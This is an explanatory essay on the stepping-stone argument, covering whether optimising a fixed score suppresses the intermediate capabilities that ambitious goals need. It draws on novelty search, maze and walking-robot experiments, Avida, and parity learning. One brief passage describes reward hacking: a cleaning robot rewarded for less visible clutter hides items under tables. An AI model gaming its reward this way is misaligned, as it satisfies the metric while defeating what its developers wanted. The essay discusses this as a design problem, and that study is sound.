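# How training towards a fixed objective can suppress the intermediate capabilities a later goal needs

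## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers usually train an AI system to improve a single score. According to the stepping-stone argument, this can backfire when the goal is hard, because many of the abilities the system needs along the way don't improve the score, so training fails to develop them or gradually removes them. The question is whether training hard for one score can stop a system from having the abilities that a later or harder goal requires.

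The idea comes from two fields: evolutionary computation, where researchers breed solutions to problems on computers, and artificial life, where researchers try to simulate how nature produces novelty. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley linked the two in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They proposed novelty search, which selects solutions for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of the goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman say the original inspiration was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they found interesting.

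### Objectives and how training uses them

An objective is the quantity that training or search lowers, such as a loss, or raises, such as a reward or fitness score. The goal is what the developer wants the system to end up doing. The two differ even in the simplest case: an optimiser lowers the loss on the training data, as the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains, while the developer wants a model that also works on new data.

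Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is essentially a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and η sets the size of the step. Stanley and Lehman compare the gradient to "hotter" and "colder" in the children's game. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

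Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the correct answer at each step. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates. A simple version starts with 100 networks with random weights, scores each one on the task, keeps the best 20, and fills the other 80 places with altered and recombined copies of those 20. Then it repeats. It needs only a score for each candidate, not slopes.

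In their basic form, all three methods select changes by their immediate effect on the score. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights, and the evolutionary algorithm discards 80 networks regardless of what their descendants might have become. Reinforcement learning can handle delayed reward, but only when the delay falls within the task. A chess program can learn to give up its queen for a win ten moves later because the win comes in the same game. It gets no reward for an ability that will only become useful after another million games of training.

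### Stepping stones

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) explains the difficulty with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, the fingers must first move together, which seems to trap them more firmly than the obvious but ineffective approach of pulling them apart. If a learner were scored on how far each finger had moved towards its open end of the tube, pushing inwards would lower the score, and a learner that kept only improvements would go on pulling.

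The position with the fingers pushed together is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution from which a later one can be reached, whether or not it scores well itself. The ability to loosen the weave is an intermediate capability, one that a system must have, or be able to acquire, before it can learn a later one. Lehman and Stanley study a machine version, in which a simulated two-legged robot scores points for the distance it travels. Walking needs a rhythmic swing of the legs, but a beginner that has discovered the swing still falls over, so it scores poorly and the search drops it. Researchers call an objective deceptive when raising the score leads away from the path to the goal.

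The argument applies only to stepping stones that score poorly on the objective, and many score well. Poor scores would matter less if developers knew which stepping stones to reward. Anyone who has played with a finger trap knows its one stepping stone, but Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal may be hard or impossible to identify beforehand.

### Never learned, lost, or learned in an unusable form

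A system can lack what a later goal requires in three ways, which discussions often conflate. It may never have acquired the ability, or it may have acquired it and then lost it as training went on. It may also have the ability in a form that later learning cannot build on, even though it passes every test of that ability.

The difference between never acquiring a capability and losing it is measurable. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move in chess games. For some models, they excluded from the training loss the positions in which the player to move is in check, about 7% of the total. Replies to check still appeared in these models' input, but the models received no training signal for producing them. Other models learned to answer check and then lost the skill, either because the signal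 stopped or because the researchers trained it away. Marosi and Antal then trained all the models on replies to check. Starting from the same probability of a legal reply, the models that had never received the signal needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as the other models needed to relearn it.

That gap depends on how completely the skill was removed. For a grammar skill in models trained on web text, where removal left much of the ability intact, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7.

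A model that "never acquired" a skill may still be close to learning it. At their most advanced checkpoints, the chess models trained without the signal needed less than 1% of the data that a fresh network needs to learn to answer check, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting the warm-up steps before the signal returned. The rest of the game had taught them most of what the skill requires. A low test score was a poor guide to how close a model was. Among models that scored near the floor, the score identified which of two models needed less training to learn the skill 53% of the time, close to chance, while a measure based on progress on the remaining data was right 85% of the time. Marosi and Antal withheld the signal on purpose, so their experiment shows how to tell the outcomes apart, but not that ordinary training for a fixed objective produces either one.

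A network can also lose an ability in more than one way. Catastrophic forgetting is the severe damage that training on new data can do to what a network learned before. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a network on invented biographies of two groups of people, and then on new people whose details overlapped with only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered even though the network never saw those biographies again, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the old memories in the same direction. This hid the facts but left their arrangement mostly intact, so in a test during the collapse they would all have seemed erased. Only the slow decline, which came from changes to individual facts, was real erasure.

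An ability in an unusable form is harder to notice, because the score looks fine. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that picture. Their representations, the ways they encode the picture internally, differ radically. In the network trained by gradient descent, what should be one concept is split across separate places, and parts that should be independent interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues compare this to badly organised software. If a network uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, an improvement to the first will not carry over to the second. They hypothesise that such disorder holds back later learning in large models,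 but the skull comparison alone cannot show whether it does.

A network can also become worse at learning in general. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) uses the term "loss of plasticity" for the way training on a sequence of tasks interferes with a network's ability to adapt to new information. This differs from forgetting, since a network could retain everything it has learned and still be slow to learn a new task.

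### A wrong objective and an unhelpful one

Much of the worry about objectives in AI is that developers will specify them badly. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which may hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. The robot earns its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a better description of the goal would fix it.

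The stepping-stone argument is about a different failure, which can occur even when the description of the goal is perfect. In the finger trap, "Are the fingers free?" describes the goal exactly but gives no help in reaching it. The teaching slides *Lecture Reward Engineering* separate the question of how well a reward frames the goal from the question of how well it assesses progress towards it.

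Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew a precise distinction between the behaviour a reward function favours and how fast an agent learns it. They call a reward function correct if the behaviour that earns the most reward under it is exactly the behaviour the designer wants. For a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, they generated about ten million reward functions at random and found some 5,000 correct ones. They then ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward each action will bring, on every correct one. All of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour when fully optimised, but they differed widely in how fast the learner reached it.

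The clearest case compares two ways of rewarding a learner for reaching a destination. The first gives a reward of +1 on arrival and nothing before, while the second gives −1 for every step until arrival. Both make the shortest route the best behaviour. Yet Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons in which the time to learn from the first reward can grow exponentially with |S|, the number of states (the distinct situations the learner can be in). With the second, on the order of |A||S|² steps is enough, where |A| is the number of actions.

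The reason is that the learner's estimates all start at zero. Every action looks equally good under the arrival bonus until the learner reaches the destination by chance, whereas under the step charge, actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps exploring.

Adding rewards along the way does not always help. In a corridor of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues gave the learner a small, constant advantage at each of 19 subgoals, and it learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the destination did speed up learning.

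An objective that misstates the goal can be a better guide than an accurate one. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, starts from the finding that when an artificial agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can benefit from giving it a goal different from the designer's own. An objective's accuracy and its usefulness are therefore separate properties.

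### Fixed, narrow and ambitious objectives

Writers in this debate rely on three adjectives, and the strength of the argument depends on which one they mean.

A fixed objective is one that the developer sets before training and leaves unchanged while the system learns. The tasks may still get harder. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself always has the objective of winning, but its opponent keeps improving.

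A narrow objective is one that only a small range of behaviour can satisfy. Copying a single picture of a skull, as in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, is both fixed and about as narrow as an objective can be. Predicting the next word across a vast body of text is just as fixed, but doing it well draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else. Writers often group the two together. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which follows up the skull experiment, imagines future models learning from a series of diverse objectives, unlike today's models, which train on one large corpus with a single objective. Whether we can learn anything about language models from the skull experiment depends partly on whether the damage comes from the objective being fixed or from its being narrow.

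Stanley and Lehman call an objective ambitious when achieving it is "anything but certain". They exempt modest objectives from their criticism. A manufacturer that sets out to become 5% more efficient will probably succeed, and so will a software company moving its product from version 2.0 to 3.0. If "ambitious" just means unlikely to succeed, ambitious objectives often fail by definition. The substantive claim is that they fail because the score does not reward the stepping stones.

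How ambitious an objective is also depends on where the learner starts. Writing a correct mathematical proof is a much more ambitious objective for a network with random weights than for one that has already learned from a large library of mathematics.

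## When progress on the score leads away from the goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, put the stepping-stone argument forward as a hypothesis: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A search that works by small changes can reach an ambitious goal only through a series of intermediate solutions.
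2. Those intermediate solutions often do not resemble the goal.
3. A search guided by an objective keeps the candidates that score closest to the goal and discards the rest.
4. Such a search therefore tends to discard the intermediates it needs. It gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

Premises 1 and 3 mostly describe how these algorithms work. Premise 2, that the intermediates don't look like the goal, is the empirical claim, and the strength of the argument depends on how often it is true.

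Lehman and Stanley support this claim with examples. Humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors, and visitors to Picbreeder mostly reached pictures of cars and butterflies through pictures that looked like something else. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* also draws examples from the history of technology. *Review Essay*, a 2026 discussion of the book, retells the case of the vacuum tube, which engineers first used to detect radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, needed more than 18,000 of them, but nobody who wanted to build a computer in 1900 had an obvious reason to work on radio receivers.

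All these examples work backwards from a success. They show that a stepping stone can look nothing like what it leads to, but not how often this happens. It would also be easy to list inventions that came from steadily improving one measure.

The claim also varies in strength between texts. In *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of their book, Stanley and Lehman (2015) say that objectives hold people back "in many cases". They go further elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Hersh (2015) quotes in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*. There they write that the greatest achievements "become less likely when they are made objectives" and that the best route to greatness is "to have no objective at all", though they exempt modest objectives. The experiments test the weaker claim, that for some goals, selecting whatever is closest to the goal is a bad way to reach it.

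### What makes an objective deceptive

David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987 for genetic algorithms, which build solutions by combining pieces of earlier ones. He called a problem deceptive if the pieces that looked good didn't combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley later used a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm doesn't reach the goal in a reasonable time.

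Taken literally, that definition makes it trivially true that deception causes failure, and it also covers problems where the score is flat and gives no direction. The narrower sense that the finger trap illustrates, in which improving the score leads away from the goal, is more useful. In a maze where robots score points for ending up near the exit, the best-scoring ones drive into the dead end closest to it. To do better, a robot must first back out, which lowers its score.

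Before novelty search, researchers could address this in three ways. They could keep the population varied by making similar candidates compete mainly with one another, add further objectives, or train on a series of tasks from easy to hard. Lehman and Stanley accept that these methods sometimes work, but they object that the first two still depend on the score, which may contain too little information to help, and that the third requires someone to know the stepping stones beforehand.

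### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the machinery of an evolutionary algorithm and replaces the score. The researcher first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour, usually as a short list of numbers. In a maze, this could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot ended up. The algorithm then runs each candidate, records its behaviour and measures how far that behaviour lies from the most similar ones seen so far:

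ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the new behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, dist is a measure of how much two behaviours differ, and k is a number the researcher sets. ρ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours, so it is large where few candidates have been. The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. A candidate whose ρ exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently. The candidates with the highest ρ become the parents of the next generation. The algorithm checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

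An example with numbers from *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) shows how selection by fitness differs from selection by novelty. Four candidates have behaviours at 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a single scale, and the novelty of each is its mean distance to its k = 2 nearest neighbours. The candidates at 0 and 21 each have neighbours at distances 10 and 11, so their novelty is 10.5. The candidates at 10 and 11 each have neighbours at distances 1 and 10, so their novelty is 5.5. The middle two have the higher fitness, so selection by fitness would keep them, while selection by novelty would keep the outer two.

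The same behaviour scores lower the second time. If another candidate now lands at 21, its two nearest neighbours are at distances 0 and 10, so its novelty is only 5. A candidate that reached 40 would score 24. The archive stops the search from earning the same reward again by returning to a place the population has left.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why rewarding new behaviour need not mean trying everything, which would take far too long. Huge numbers of different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. The algorithm they used also starts with small networks and adds to them, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. For example, their two-legged robot earns reward for falling over in a new way. Once it has used up the easy ways of falling, it can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

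### The maze and the walking robot

For their main test, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the rough direction of the goal. They used the evolutionary algorithm NEAT, which starts with small networks, and varied only the reward, keeping NEAT's settings the same.

In the fitness runs, a network's score was b − d, where d was the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the trial and b was a constant that kept scores positive. In the novelty runs, a network's behaviour was defined as the robot's final position, and the difference between two behaviours was the squared distance between the two final positions. As a control, a third set of runs gave every network a random score.

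The medium map, one of two, had dead ends close to the goal. Solving the hard map required going through areas that scored much worse than its dead ends. Each method had 40 runs on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations (trials of a single network) per run.

| Basis for selection | Medium map: runs solved | Medium map: average evaluations needed | Hard map: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
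| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

Selecting for closeness to the goal solved the medium map, but took about three times as long as novelty search. Times varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. On the hard map, selecting for closeness did no better than random selection. Novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations in the runs that solved the map.

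The fitness runs used NEAT's mechanism for maintaining variety in the population, so a lack of variety doesn't fully explain their failure. The result also doesn't depend on NEAT, since Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced it in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm.

Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the result shows what happens when deception is severe, but not how common it is. Their experiment in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* partly addresses this by running each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more than the other two methods. But every method did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley read this as tentative evidence that some specific goals can't be reached from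 a random start with any of these methods.

The walking experiment used a task that nobody had designed to be deceptive. The two-legged robot had no torso, and its network had only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. Lehman and Stanley scored the fitness runs on the squared distance travelled. They described behaviour in the novelty runs by the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second.

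Over 50 runs of each method, the robots produced by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best novelty robot walked 13.7 metres and the best fitness robot 6.8. The gaits also differed as expected. About 80% of novelty runs produced the rhythmic leg swing that walking needs, while more than 40% of fitness runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. The advantage was less uniform than in the hard maze, though, with distances varying much more between novelty runs (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres) than between fitness runs (1.04 metres).

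### Why the description of behaviour matters so much

In the maze, novelty search ignored the goal, but it also received more information than the search for fitness did, because a final position is two numbers and a distance to the goal is only one. Lehman and Stanley ran a variant that helps to separate these effects. They used the fitness score as the description of behaviour, which rewarded robots for ending at an unusual distance from the goal, whether near or far. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

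Dropping the preference for closeness helped, but it produced only a fraction of the full improvement. All points on a circle around the goal are the same distance from it, so distance alone cannot always distinguish a robot stuck in a dead end from one that has found the way round. Much of novelty search's success seems to have come from describing robots in a way that could distinguish the two.

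The level of detail mattered less. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route (400 numbers) did not significantly harm the search, and neither did most coarser descriptions. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, the search took about three times as long but still found solutions.

Removing two of the outer walls hurt novelty search far more. Robots could now leave the maze and reach new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. The walls had helped novelty search because they left a robot few ways to be different except by getting better at finding its way around.

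These results help to reconcile conflicting reports about large behaviour spaces. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites three earlier studies that found novelty search can perform poorly when the space is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task. Yet the search still worked when Lehman and Stanley used 400 numbers to describe each behaviour, and it failed with only two once the walls were removed. Its success seems to depend on how easily a candidate can be new in a useless way.

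People who know the task usually choose the description to prevent this. Meyerson and Miikkulainen note that a robot's final position is more relevant to solving a maze than the direction it faces at the end. A search for new final directions would also be a novelty search, but a robot could face every direction without leaving the start. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticizes this reliance on the practitioner, because the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on what the practitioner believes.

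That weakens one of the method's main attractions. The developer doesn't need to know what the stepping stones are, but does need to know how they will differ from the failures. This is easier than designing a series of graded tasks, and in a maze it is simple. It is much less clear how to do it for a goal like writing good proofs.

### Is it more than even coverage?

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx offer a simpler account of why the method works. They argue that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like drawing behaviours uniformly at random. Researchers can't do this directly by picking networks at random, because the relationship between networks and behaviours is complicated. If most random networks drive into the nearest wall, picking networks at random will mostly sample that one behaviour, whereas novelty search samples behaviours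 more evenly.

On this account, the method spreads out until it covers the places a robot can reach, which happen to include the goal, without identifying any stepping stones. The time this takes depends on the share of possible behaviours that would count as success. That share is reasonable inside a walled maze but tiny once the robot can leave. It also shrinks quickly as the description of a behaviour includes more numbers. If each number can take ten values, two numbers give 100 possible behaviours and six give a million.

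Covering the space also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, grew archives by randomly altering earlier points and keeping any new point that was far enough from the rest. They then drew a ball around each point and measured how much of the space the balls filled. The balls filled about 43% of the area in two dimensions but about 0.5% of the volume in six, where the best possible arrangement would fill 37%.

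Bowman and Grindrod nevertheless think that a method with an archive should do better than uniform random search in some ways, because it can use its record of where it has been. Some evidence also suggests that the method does more than spread out. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue that it favours candidates whose offspring behave in widely different ways. Such candidates would be useful starting points for later search, whatever the goal.

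Uniform coverage also has a drawback once the search finds a solution, because novelty search rewards improvements to it only if they happen to look new. In Mouret's experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but adding fitness produced more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining promising results from novelty search with an ordinary objective.

### Splitting the objective instead of abandoning it

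In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) found another way to handle deceptive problems, one that keeps the goal. They attribute the difficulty to adding everything up into one score, so they split the score into parts and choose parents by lexicase selection.

To choose a parent, lexicase selection puts the parts in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the parts run out. It reshuffles the parts for each new parent. Suppose candidate A scores 9 on one part and 0 on another, while candidate B scores 2 and 5. Ordinary selection compares the totals, 9 and 7, and picks A. Lexicase selection picks B whenever the second part comes first, which is half the time. A candidate with a poor total can therefore survive if it does best on one part.

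Boldi and colleagues tried this on a deceptive maze like the one Lehman and Stanley used. They divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and measured the robot's progress towards the goal separately in each. A robot that backs out of a dead end loses progress in that region, but it may be the only one to make progress in the region beyond. The search never reached the goal with a single score, but it did with all three divisions, and faster than MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best solution found for each kind of behaviour.

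Their other task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. A tour of 63 squares scores almost perfectly, but a complete tour may look entirely different. Splitting the board into 16 or 64 parts again worked better than MAP-Elites, producing longer tours.

Splitting the score didn't require much insight into the maze. Dividing each trial into stretches of time worked about as well as dividing the map into regions. Lehman and Stanley concluded in their 2011 paper that to achieve your highest goals you must be willing to abandon them. Boldi and colleagues reply that you must be willing to "decompose them" and work on the parts, possibly in random order.

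The single score failed, as the stepping-stone argument predicts. But every part of the split score was fixed in advance and came from the original goal, which undercuts the argument's other claim, that the only solution is to search without a goal. The evidence is limited to two small tasks with ten runs each, and both have scores that divide naturally into pieces. The score would be harder to split on a task that is judged only once, at the end.

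### From mazes to science and education

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* applies the argument to schools, research funding and personal ambition. The mathematician Hersh welcomed it as quantitative support for letting scientists follow their interests, and suggested that searching for the new and interesting would be more practical even for problems like cancer and poverty.

The experiments can't support that much. Research is unbounded, like the open maze, so a funding agency that rewarded proposals only for being different could expect the same result. Hersh points out that a result also has to matter. Stanley and Lehman don't recommend novelty alone, either. *Review Essay* explains that they want people to pursue what is interesting, and that they trust experts to recognise junk without a set of rules. That is sensible, but the experiments measured distance between behaviours, not expert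 judgement about what is interesting, so the book has to rely on history and Picbreeder for this part of its case.

A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the maze example and suggests A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It ranks partial routes by their length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. It keeps the alternatives in memory, so a dead end only sends it back to the next-best route. The goal guides this search throughout, and the search still succeeds.

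This is a fair reply to the book's popular version of the maze, and it suggests that the real fault is discarding alternatives. It is a weaker reply to the experiment. Lehman and Stanley stress that they are searching for a network that can steer, not for a route, and nobody knows which networks lie on the way to a good one.

Other critics say that novelty is just another objective, though this disagreement is mostly about what the word "objective" means. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular place and depends on what has come before. Bowman and Grindrod still see "meta-objectives" in it, namely to spread widely and to leave no large gaps. Novelty is an objective in the broad sense that the search tries to increase it, and its formula never changes. But the behaviours it rewards change as the archive fills,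 so a search can't settle permanently at one peak.

A more serious challenge comes from ambitious goals that people did achieve on purpose. *Review Essay* gives the moon landings as an example and offers a reply on the book's behalf. By the 1960s, engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to approach, which they couldn't do in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. This reply is plausible, but it nearly makes the argument impossible to refute, because any goal that people reach deliberately can be reclassified as one whose steps were already visible. To avoid this, someone would have to judge which goals have visible steps before anyone knows the outcome.

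Lehman and Stanley also concede that there may be a trade-off between pursuing a specific, "not-too-ambitious" objective and finding many interesting things that nobody asked for. Even if they are right about objectives, giving them up does not guarantee the result one originally wanted.

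## When the score says nothing until the goal is reached

In the mazes, the score changed with every move, although it often rewarded moves in the wrong direction. In many other tasks, the score doesn't change until the learner succeeds. For example, a proof with one step missing may score no higher than a blank page. A flat score doesn't push the learner away from stepping stones, but it also doesn't help training keep one that turns up by chance.

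A combination lock with four dials of ten digits shows how many more tries a search can take without feedback on partial progress. A thief who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough, because the thief can keep each correct digit while looking for the next.

### An experiment with evolving programs

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, ran this comparison in Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

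Programs gained extra energy by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logical function. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings match and 0 elsewhere. Only one instruction in Avida's language performs logic, and a program must use it at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions. Computing one of the simplest functions multiplied a program's energy by 2 and computing EQU multiplied it by 32, but an output with even one wrong bit earned no reward.

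| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genotypes than those rewarded for all nine functions, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were smaller and copied themselves faster. But no selection preserved the simpler functions in these populations. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first EQU program could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, and typically seven. In the one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU depended on 35 instructions when it first appeared, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

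No particular simpler function was essential. Withdrawing the reward for one or two of them lowered the success rate from 46% to 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. A designer in this setting would not need to know the exact route, only to reward enough useful simpler functions along the way. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that builds on other useful ones, and reply that evolutionary theory requires this. The complaint still has some force for someone designing a training objective, because the experiment shows what a good set of intermediate rewards achieves but not how hard it is to find one.

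Even when every simpler function was rewarded, some populations reached EQU through mutations that reduced fitness. In the traced population, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in its line of descent, and 18 of the changes up to that point had reduced fitness. The change just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals had that genotype, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation at the step before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed those three routes, although it might have found others.

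### Parity, where partial knowledge earns nothing

Parity is a mathematical version of the same problem that is simple enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of n bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them, which is −1 when an odd number of those k bits are −1. The learner sees random inputs with their answers and has to work out which k bits determine the answer.

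Suppose the answer is y = x₁x₂x₃ and the learner has already found out that x₁ and x₂ matter.

| x₁ | x₂ | y if x₃ = +1 | y if x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Every row contains +1 once and −1 once, so someone who knows x₁ and x₂ can predict y no better than chance. The correlation between x₁x₂ and the answer is E[x₁x₂ · x₁x₂x₃] = E[x₃] = 0, where E is the average over all inputs and x₁ and x₂ drop out because their squares are always 1. The correlation is also zero for every other incomplete subset of the relevant bits, whatever the value of k. A learner that has nine of ten relevant bits therefore scores the same as one that has none, and there are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits from thirty.

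Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved what this does to gradient descent. They pick the target at random from all 2^d parities of d bits and ask how much the gradient at given weights w would differ from one target to another. The variance is at most

G(w)² / 2^d

where G(w) limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct. The bound holds for networks of any size and shape. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer did no better than chance at around 30 bits, even after long training.

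The proof assumes uniformly random inputs and a randomly chosen parity. To show that a weak gradient makes training fail, it also assumes that the learner receives each gradient with a tiny error. That last assumption matters because the data contain enough information to identify the parity. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can recover it from roughly as many error-free examples as there are bits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, can learn parities in a time that grows as a fixed power of the number of bits. This requires very small batches and a carefully constructed starting network, though the construction doesn't depend on the target parity. The impossibility result therefore covers training with imprecise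 gradients, but not every procedure that follows a gradient.

### A staircase to the same answer

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared parity with a function that contains its own intermediate steps:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The last term is the parity from the table above. The three terms are uncorrelated, so each adds 1 to the average squared error until the network learns it:

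| Terms the network has learned | Error when the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone | Error when the target is the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

On the staircase, learning each term lowers the error and makes the next term easier to find. A network that already computes x₁ only has to find the one bit to multiply it by. For a staircase of ten terms over 30 bits, a learner that checked one extra bit at a time would need at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 checks. For parity on ten of the 30 bits, there are about 30 million possible subsets, and a partly correct subset doesn't lower the error.

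Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on both targets with 30 bits and ten terms. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but made no progress on the ten-bit parity alone. Both targets had the same highest term, so the difference came from the staircase's lower terms.

Their theorem covers any function with the staircase property, meaning that every term of two or more variables contains another term of the function with exactly one variable fewer. They prove that a network can learn such a function in time that grows polynomially with the number of bits, the number of terms and the spread of the terms' sizes. In the proof, the network's neurons square their inputs and are trained one at a time, layer by layer. This differs from ordinary training, although they used a standard network and SGD in the experiment. They also conjecture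 that gradient descent on networks of this general type fails on a long staircase if the lower steps are missing.

### Progress behind a flat loss

A network can be learning even while its loss curve is flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every main type solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. In most of them the error barely moved for a long time and then suddenly collapsed.

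SGD probably didn't find the right bits by random search. Such a search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished very early, but in a million trials none finished far ahead of the rest. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the result with a single neuron that starts with equal weights on all n bits and switches on when most bits are +1. The gradient for bit i depends on how y · xᵢ correlates with whether the neuron is on. If bit i is relevant, it cancels and y · xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits; otherwise it is a product of k + 1 bits. When k is even, the shorter product has a slightly stronger correlation, so the relevant weights get a slightly stronger push. Training amplifies this difference long before it affects the error. When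 Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, they saw steady progress during the plateau and could distinguish it from training on pure noise.

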